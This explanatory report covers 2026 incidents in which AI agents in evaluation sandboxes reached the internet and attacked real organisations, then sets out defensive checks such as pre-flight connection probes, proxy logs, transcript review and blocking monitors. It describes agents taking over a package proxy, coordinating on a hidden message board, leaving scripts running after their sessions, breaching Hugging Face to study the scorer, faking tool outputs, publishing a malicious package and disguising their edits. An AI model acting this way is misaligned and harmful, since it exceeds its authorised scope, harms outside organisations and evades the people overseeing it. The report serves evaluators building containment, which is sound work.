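The board let agents do things that a single run couldn't. The agent that started the board later passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of other agents. Some agents left scripts that would keep running after their own runs ended and report how the scorer worked. Others risked failing their own tasks to test an idea for the group.

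On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material from the earlier attack still in Artifactory's cache. It included what they needed to create a new administrator login, so they didn't have to discover the original flaw again.

Wiping the server on July 6 couldn't undo what the research model had learned in training. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents were using Artifactory to communicate and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed one training run that contributed to the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. This helps explain why agents built a new message board so soon after the old one disappeared.

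### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. The agent that started the main board had one such task. The program discarded the faulty code's output, so the bug couldn't reveal the flag. After working this out, the agent posted a request for ideas.

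Agents with impossible tasks tried many other approaches. The tasks involved real software, so an obvious step was to look for another version of the program or a published exploit, which led agents to Artifactory, one of the few services they could reach. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they could reason for longer. The 93% figure probably reflects both effects, because agents stop once they solve their task, so those that are stuck have more time to explore.

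In the May training runs, the network restrictions made tasks impossible. The spreadsheet task needed files from Google Drive, but OpenAI had blocked internet access. OpenAI says it didn't intend to create such tasks. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by checking that each task can be solved with the access its sandbox has, and by giving the agent an acceptable way to report that a task can't be solved.

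### Were the agents after answers or the scorer?

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. The August technical report likewise describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Within hours of starting the main board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. But they had also read the benchmark's paper, which led them to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include this check. The agents could have passed by submitting their flags, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

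Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
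| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified each agent by one main reason, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These numbers are rough because the researchers didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, a record of somebody else's successful attempt could reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it.

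Still, their explanation fits the events better than OpenAI's first account, because agents that already had the flags had little need to steal them. OpenAI's August summary partly supports this. It calls looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident, but also says that most agents already had the correct flag and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer. So hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

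Both accounts report that agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

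The independent investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the period it covered and could redact non-public information. The researchers say no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To read them, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. At least 96 transcripts contained tool results that the agents had faked, although every fake the researchers found was an obvious small test.

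### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym from running, initially denied all outbound network access to the sandboxes on its research platform, and required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine. It blocked the sandboxes' access to Artifactory and later removed it from the platform. It also deleted private network links to WebCache. On July 25, it stopped all work with the research model.

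The longer-term changes to the network are meant to hold even if agents take over a machine or a service:

- **No indirect access.** High-risk workloads can no longer reach the internet directly or through another service. For specific workflows, they can use a service that supplies cached internet content.
- **Two layers of network rules.** One layer applies at the sandbox and another, independent one to the surrounding cluster. A service that agents take over should not be able to change its own limits.
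- **Safer supporting services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these sandboxes can still reach.
- **More monitoring.** Detection systems look for attempts to get around the rules and for unusually large transfers.

The ban on indirect access addresses the main failure. The cached internet service could still become another message board if several sandboxes can write to it or see each other's requests.

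OpenAI has also expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI improved the system to detect this kind of behavior better after studying the incident. In training, OpenAI is rewarding models for recognizing broken tasks and stopping safely, and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources.

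### GitLab's recommendations for package proxies

GitLab, which makes software development tools, published four recommendations two weeks before OpenAI's full report. That report makes it possible to judge how much each would have helped:

| Recommendation | Likely effect on this incident |
|---|---|
| Block the proxy's administrative and login routes, which installers don't need | It would have stopped the June 26 takeover. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable login routes by July 6, and agents got out by another route two days later |
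| Let the proxy connect only to the registries it serves | It would have cut off most outside sites, though not necessarily GitHub, whose files this server also cached |
| Alert staff to unusual traffic | It could have revealed the message board early, since the agents' messages and files filled more than a million cache entries |
| Protect any service that an untrusted sandbox can reach as if it faced the public internet | It would have been a strong reason to require logins and limit what each client could do |

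Limiting where the proxy can connect looks like the most useful measure, because it would have worked against several different flaws. A firewall outside the proxy has to enforce the limit, since an agent that gained administrator access to the proxy could change the proxy's own settings.

GitLab's list doesn't directly cover communication between sandboxes. A separate cache for each run would prevent agents from seeing one another's requests, but the same packages would have to be downloaded many times. A frozen snapshot served as plain files would be simpler. It would have no accounts, no internet connection and nowhere for agents to write, but it couldn't supply packages that weren't already in the snapshot.

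Fixing known flaws is necessary but not enough. ToolsLib (2026) reports that JFrog's July update, version 7.161.15, fixed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI's findings. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned that attackers were reportedly exploiting another Artifactory flaw, which affected versions before 7.161.20. An evaluator who had installed the July fix would have needed to update again.

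Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to harden internal package registries and build caches that sandboxes can reach, because agents can use them to break out (*OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository*, 2026).

### Was the model or the sandbox at fault?

Security companies have mostly blamed the sandbox's design. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says the whole escalation ran through one piece of shared infrastructure that had more access than it needed. Docker's *17,600 Actions* similarly calls the permitted service "the escape path". Docker sells sandboxes for agents, so it has an interest in this view, but the events support it.

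OpenAI says it tested the sandbox and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. This is a fair defense against the charge that it left the internet open, as evaluators did by accident in some other incidents. But the first message board didn't depend on any flaw, and the configuration may also have made the later flaws more dangerous. According to ToolsLib, JFrog wrote in its release notes that the vulnerabilities could combine into a critical attack when a setting called Anonymous Access is on. The setting is off by default, and JFrog doesn't recommend it for production. OpenAI's timeline shows that requests to the rebuilt server succeeded without a login, so some form of anonymous access was evidently available.

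The argument for blaming the model is that it didn't have to use the open route. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied about AI. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI itself describes the agents' behavior as misaligned and traces part of it to training that had rewarded similar shortcuts. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt.

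That result supports giving agents clearer instructions, but it doesn't make a weak sandbox acceptable. ExploitGym's instructions already told agents to use only the intended vulnerability. Evaluators who want to measure a model's maximum capability also often remove the safeguards that restrain it in ordinary use, so the sandbox for such a test has to contain a model that is actively trying to get out.

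Schneier holds OpenAI responsible. He asks why the authorities aren't charging it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the incident to the Morris Worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet. People at OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, and responders let the June evaluation continue after seeing similar activity. In July, OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the package server. The leaders handling that response didn't know how significant the message board was, and OpenAI now says it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

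## How can evaluators check that the restrictions hold?

The most direct check is to try connections from inside the sandbox before the agent starts, including several that should fail. Evaluators can then use request logs and transcripts to see what the agent did with its access. The need for such checks became obvious in the summer of 2026, when four AI companies learned that their models had attacked real organisations from test environments that should have been offline.

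### Irregular's open test environments

All four companies had hired Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a fictional company's computers to retrieve a secret string. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it did have access. Claude broke into three organisations:

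- **A company that shared the fictional target's name.** In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and attacked the real one instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it didn't stop for that reason.
- **A security company that scans Python packages.** Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them was the company's scanner. Claude stole credentials from it and used them to get further into the company's systems.
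- **A company found by scanning.** An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't look for them until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then found all three within two days. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

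Irregular notified the other developers in late July. OpenAI (2026) says that its model exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta disclosed on August 5 that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside organisation, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Google didn't confirm its case until September. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reports that Gemini guessed a password at one company and found working passwords for two others in a public database. Google says the model stopped in all three cases. The headline is misleading because Gemini didn't need to break out of Irregular's environment, which already had an open connection.

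Nobody outside Irregular knows how many intrusions there were. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular gave no total, and quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who complains that an outside reader can't test anything in the account. In November, Irregular's chief executive said more plainly that the company hadn't configured the isolation controls for these tests (EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026)).

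### Why the models didn't catch the mistake

An evaluator can't rely on the agent to notice that a supposedly closed network is open. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificate authorities behind its connections. That conclusion was poor, but unfamiliar authorities are normal in sandboxes that use TLS interception.

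The prompt made the mistake worse by stating something false. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims like "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network, while a false claim gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

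Irregular also needs a better way to choose names. It says it normally checks that a fictional company's name isn't already in use, but it missed this domain. It now plans to repeat the check before each run because people keep registering new domains. A name ending in `.test`, which the internet's naming rules reserve for testing, would avoid collisions but make the exercise look less realistic.

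### UK AISI's deliberately open network

UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that it deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. A connection test would therefore have found nothing wrong. UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and the 19 unsanctioned actions mentioned earlier occurred in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

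In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, and some of those agents reused the accounts it had set up. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another agent had left in public. According to OpenAI, it also exposed a DNS server in its test environment to the internet, and the server contained exploit code.

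The activity began on July 25. UK AISI noticed it on July 28, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. Detection was much faster than in the Irregular incidents, but it involved some luck. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, and the agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent that used only ordinary web connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

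UK AISI acknowledges that the agents' instructions didn't specify how they could use the internet. It is adding the finer network controls it already had in its other evaluations to its hacking exercises, where staff will have to justify internet access.

### Testing connections before the agent starts

A pre-flight probe is a test connection that the harness makes from inside the sandbox before the agent's first command. The harness finishes setting up the task, applies the agent's network policy, and runs the probes under the agent's user account. If any result is wrong, the harness discards the sandbox and starts again, so the agent never runs in the faulty sandbox and nobody has to decide later whether to keep a score from it.

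In this example, the sandbox should reach only PyPI, through an egress proxy. The evaluator runs a small public server that accepts and records any connection.

| Probe | Correct result | What the wrong result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Install a small package with pip | Succeeds | The agent would fail tasks because of the network |
| Request the evaluator's server through the proxy | Refused | The allowlist is too broad |
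| Ignore the proxy settings and connect to the server's numeric address | Fails | Programs can bypass the proxy |
| Repeat the direct connection over IPv6 | Fails | The firewall covers only IPv4 |
| Look up a random name in the evaluator's own domain | No query reaches the domain's name server | The agent could send data out through DNS |
| Connect to the cloud metadata address | Fails | The agent might obtain cloud credentials |
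| Connect to another sandbox | Fails | Runs could share answers |
| Clone the task's project from GitHub | Fails | The looser setup policy is still in force |

The install in the first row has to succeed because a sandbox with a broken network would pass every other probe. Failures are easier to interpret when a probe contacts the evaluator's own server, since somebody else's website might simply be down. A successful connection can also mislead, because some of Hawk's sandboxes accept a connection before the proxy has reached the destination. The evaluator should therefore check whether the request arrived at the server.

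The metadata and internal probes matter most when sandboxes share a machine with something valuable. For example, *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents that ran up to 252 sandboxes at once on the machine that trained the model.

A probe is useful only if someone has specified the correct result beforehand. One outbound request would have revealed that Irregular's test machines were online. But the two companies understood the setup differently, and Irregular says that some realistic tests need internet access. If its staff had believed that this test needed it, they would have treated a successful connection as the correct result. A developer that hires an outside tester should therefore agree with the tester on the list of probes and see the results, or run the probes itself.

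### Boundary-Bench and the cost of restrictions

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) describe Boundary-Bench, a tool for testing coding agents under security restrictions. Before each run, probes check every restriction, and the run starts only if all of them are active. If an attempt fails this check, or the harness or the model provider's service crashes, the researchers log and exclude the attempt, then repeat it until they have three valid attempts per task. They never rerun a scored attempt, which prevents them from discarding results they don't like.

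One study tested 12 combinations of a model and a harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, at three levels of restriction. At the loosest level, the agent runs as root with an open network. The middle level removes only root access. The strictest level also limits the network to a fixed allowlist, makes most of the filesystem read-only and removes further privileges.

Under the strictest policy, all 12 agents solved fewer tasks and cost more per task. Claude Sonnet 5's solve rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost per task rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's solve rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost per task rose by 167.3%. Most of the additional failures were runs that reached the time limit or finished with a wrong solution, so agents seldom gave up early when the policy blocked them.

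It would be wrong to blame the network rules for most of the lost points. Davidovich and colleagues published separate results at the middle level for two of the models:

| Model and harness | Measure | Root, open network | Ordinary user, open network | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | Tasks solved | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | Cost of all 89 tasks | $13.28 | $14.25 | $15.41 |
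| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | Tasks solved | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | Cost of all 89 tasks | $46.20 | $81.59 | $123.49 |

Losing root access accounts for 15.3 of the 18 points Luna lost. Grok did slightly better under the strictest policy than with root access removed and the network open, although its cost kept rising. With three attempts per task, small differences could be due to chance. The strictest level also changes several things at once, so the study can't isolate the effect of the allowlist.

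A restriction can also make a task impossible, and connection probes won't reveal that. Davidovich and colleagues reran each task's reference solution under the strictest policy. The solutions still worked for 50 tasks. They wrote new solutions for another 32 and concluded that the remaining seven can't be solved under the policy. Some scorers also needed fixing. In one task, agents' success rate under the strictest policy was 0% with the original scorer and 80.6% with a corrected one.

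Checking that a task can be solved also helps with containment, as the ExploitGym runs suggested. Anthropic now asks its partners to make this check. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began when Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target. UK AISI also found that a faulty prompt had made some of its runs appear impossible to complete within the intended scope.

### Reading the configuration and attacking the sandbox

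Hawk doesn't yet run pre-flight probes or check a configuration automatically. Before a sensitive run, METR tells users to generate the sandbox's final settings and confirm that the permitted domains, address ranges and groups contain only what they intended. They should look especially for `world` or `*`, either of which can allow access to the whole internet. If the sandbox uses Hawk's egress proxy, the domain list in those settings is empty, and users have to read the permitted hosts in the proxy's own network policy. Someone who didn't know this could take the empty list to mean that the sandbox is offline.

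Reading the settings can reveal an unwanted host that no probe tried, but it can't show that the cluster enforces the rules. If a Kubernetes cluster ignores network policies, only a probe would reveal the open connection. The two checks catch different mistakes and take little effort, so a sensitive evaluation should use both.

Neither is likely to find a new flaw in a permitted service. OpenAI's sandboxes in July might have passed every probe in the example above, because their direct connections were blocked and the agents got out through the package mirror. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its partners to use the model itself to look for such flaws. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely and run it without internet access, ideally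 inside a second sandbox.

This tests unusual routes better than a fixed list of connections does, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure. The real evaluation may include thousands of runs, and one of them may include an attempt that the test didn't cover. Anthropic therefore recommends testing at length before the evaluation begins.

### What request logs and audit mode can show

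A proxy's log can show which outside resources an agent requested, and this is often enough to identify a copied answer. Hawk's proxy records the method, host, path and status code of each request it forwards, along with the rule that permitted it. If the log shows that the agent successfully downloaded the release that fixes the bug in its task, the evaluator has good reason to doubt the score. The log also shows which rules are too broad.

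The proxy log is weaker evidence that nothing happened than that something did. METR warns that the log can lose records, and the proxy records refused requests only up to a limit. The log also omits the contents of headers, so it wouldn't show a password that an agent hid in one. Traffic that bypasses the proxy and searches that run on the model provider's servers don't appear at all. A logged download also doesn't prove that the agent used the file.

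Audit mode logs forbidden requests without blocking them, so it can't show that the block works or how an agent would respond to being blocked. An agent that can download a fix in audit mode has no reason to look for other routes, whereas Poolside's agents did look for them after losing access to GitHub.

Sometimes an agent's score doesn't show that it broke the rules, so network records are the only evidence. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write specialised programs for SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The agent received 80% of the formulas in each of 189 families, and a separate server kept the other 20% to test whether the programs worked on new cases. Verified checkers confirmed the programs' answers.

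Those checkers show that an answer is correct, but not that the agent had never seen the formula. The formulas come from the SAT community's benchmark database, so an agent with internet access might download the hidden ones and tailor its program to them, and the program's answers would still be correct. To rule this out, an evaluator has to block the download or have a reliable record that it didn't happen.

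### What transcript review can and cannot show

A transcript contains the agent's commands, their output and often its reasoning, so it can show why the agent made a request. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing transcripts. A later review of its internal evaluations found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, which is a poor way to find rare events. Its three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample only a 47% chance. A pre-flight probe is far more efficient because it can find an open connection even if no agent misuses it.

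Irregular argues that reviewing everything is hard too. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and most monitoring tools also flag the attacks that the agent is supposed to make in a hacking test. These difficulties are real, but Anthropic searched its 141,006 runs and found all three incidents in two days. It looked for any sign that a model had reached the internet from a sealed environment, which is more specific than looking for suspicious behavior.

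Network records can make that search even easier. If a sandbox should be offline, any successful connection to the outside is a fault, regardless of the agent's intent. This rule wouldn't have helped UK AISI, because its agents were allowed to use the internet. Someone had to distinguish downloading a tool from contacting a stranger, which requires knowledge of the task.

Automated reviewers such as Cursor's can also make mistakes, and transcripts can be incomplete or misleading. A program left running in the background may make connections that never appear in its output, and some agents in the Hugging Face incident faked the results of their own tools. Logs kept outside the sandbox are harder for an agent to alter, so they are worth comparing with the transcript.

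### Stopping a run in time

A review after the run can correct a score but can't undo an attack. Anthropic has therefore built a classifier that watches its evaluations for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the command before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task automatically matters because people don't always act on alerts. In June, OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. UK AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run.

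Anthropic now asks partners that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to run hacking evaluations offline by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the evaluator has to verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. Semafor reports that Irregular has gone further and cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. Before an evaluation that needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted scope.
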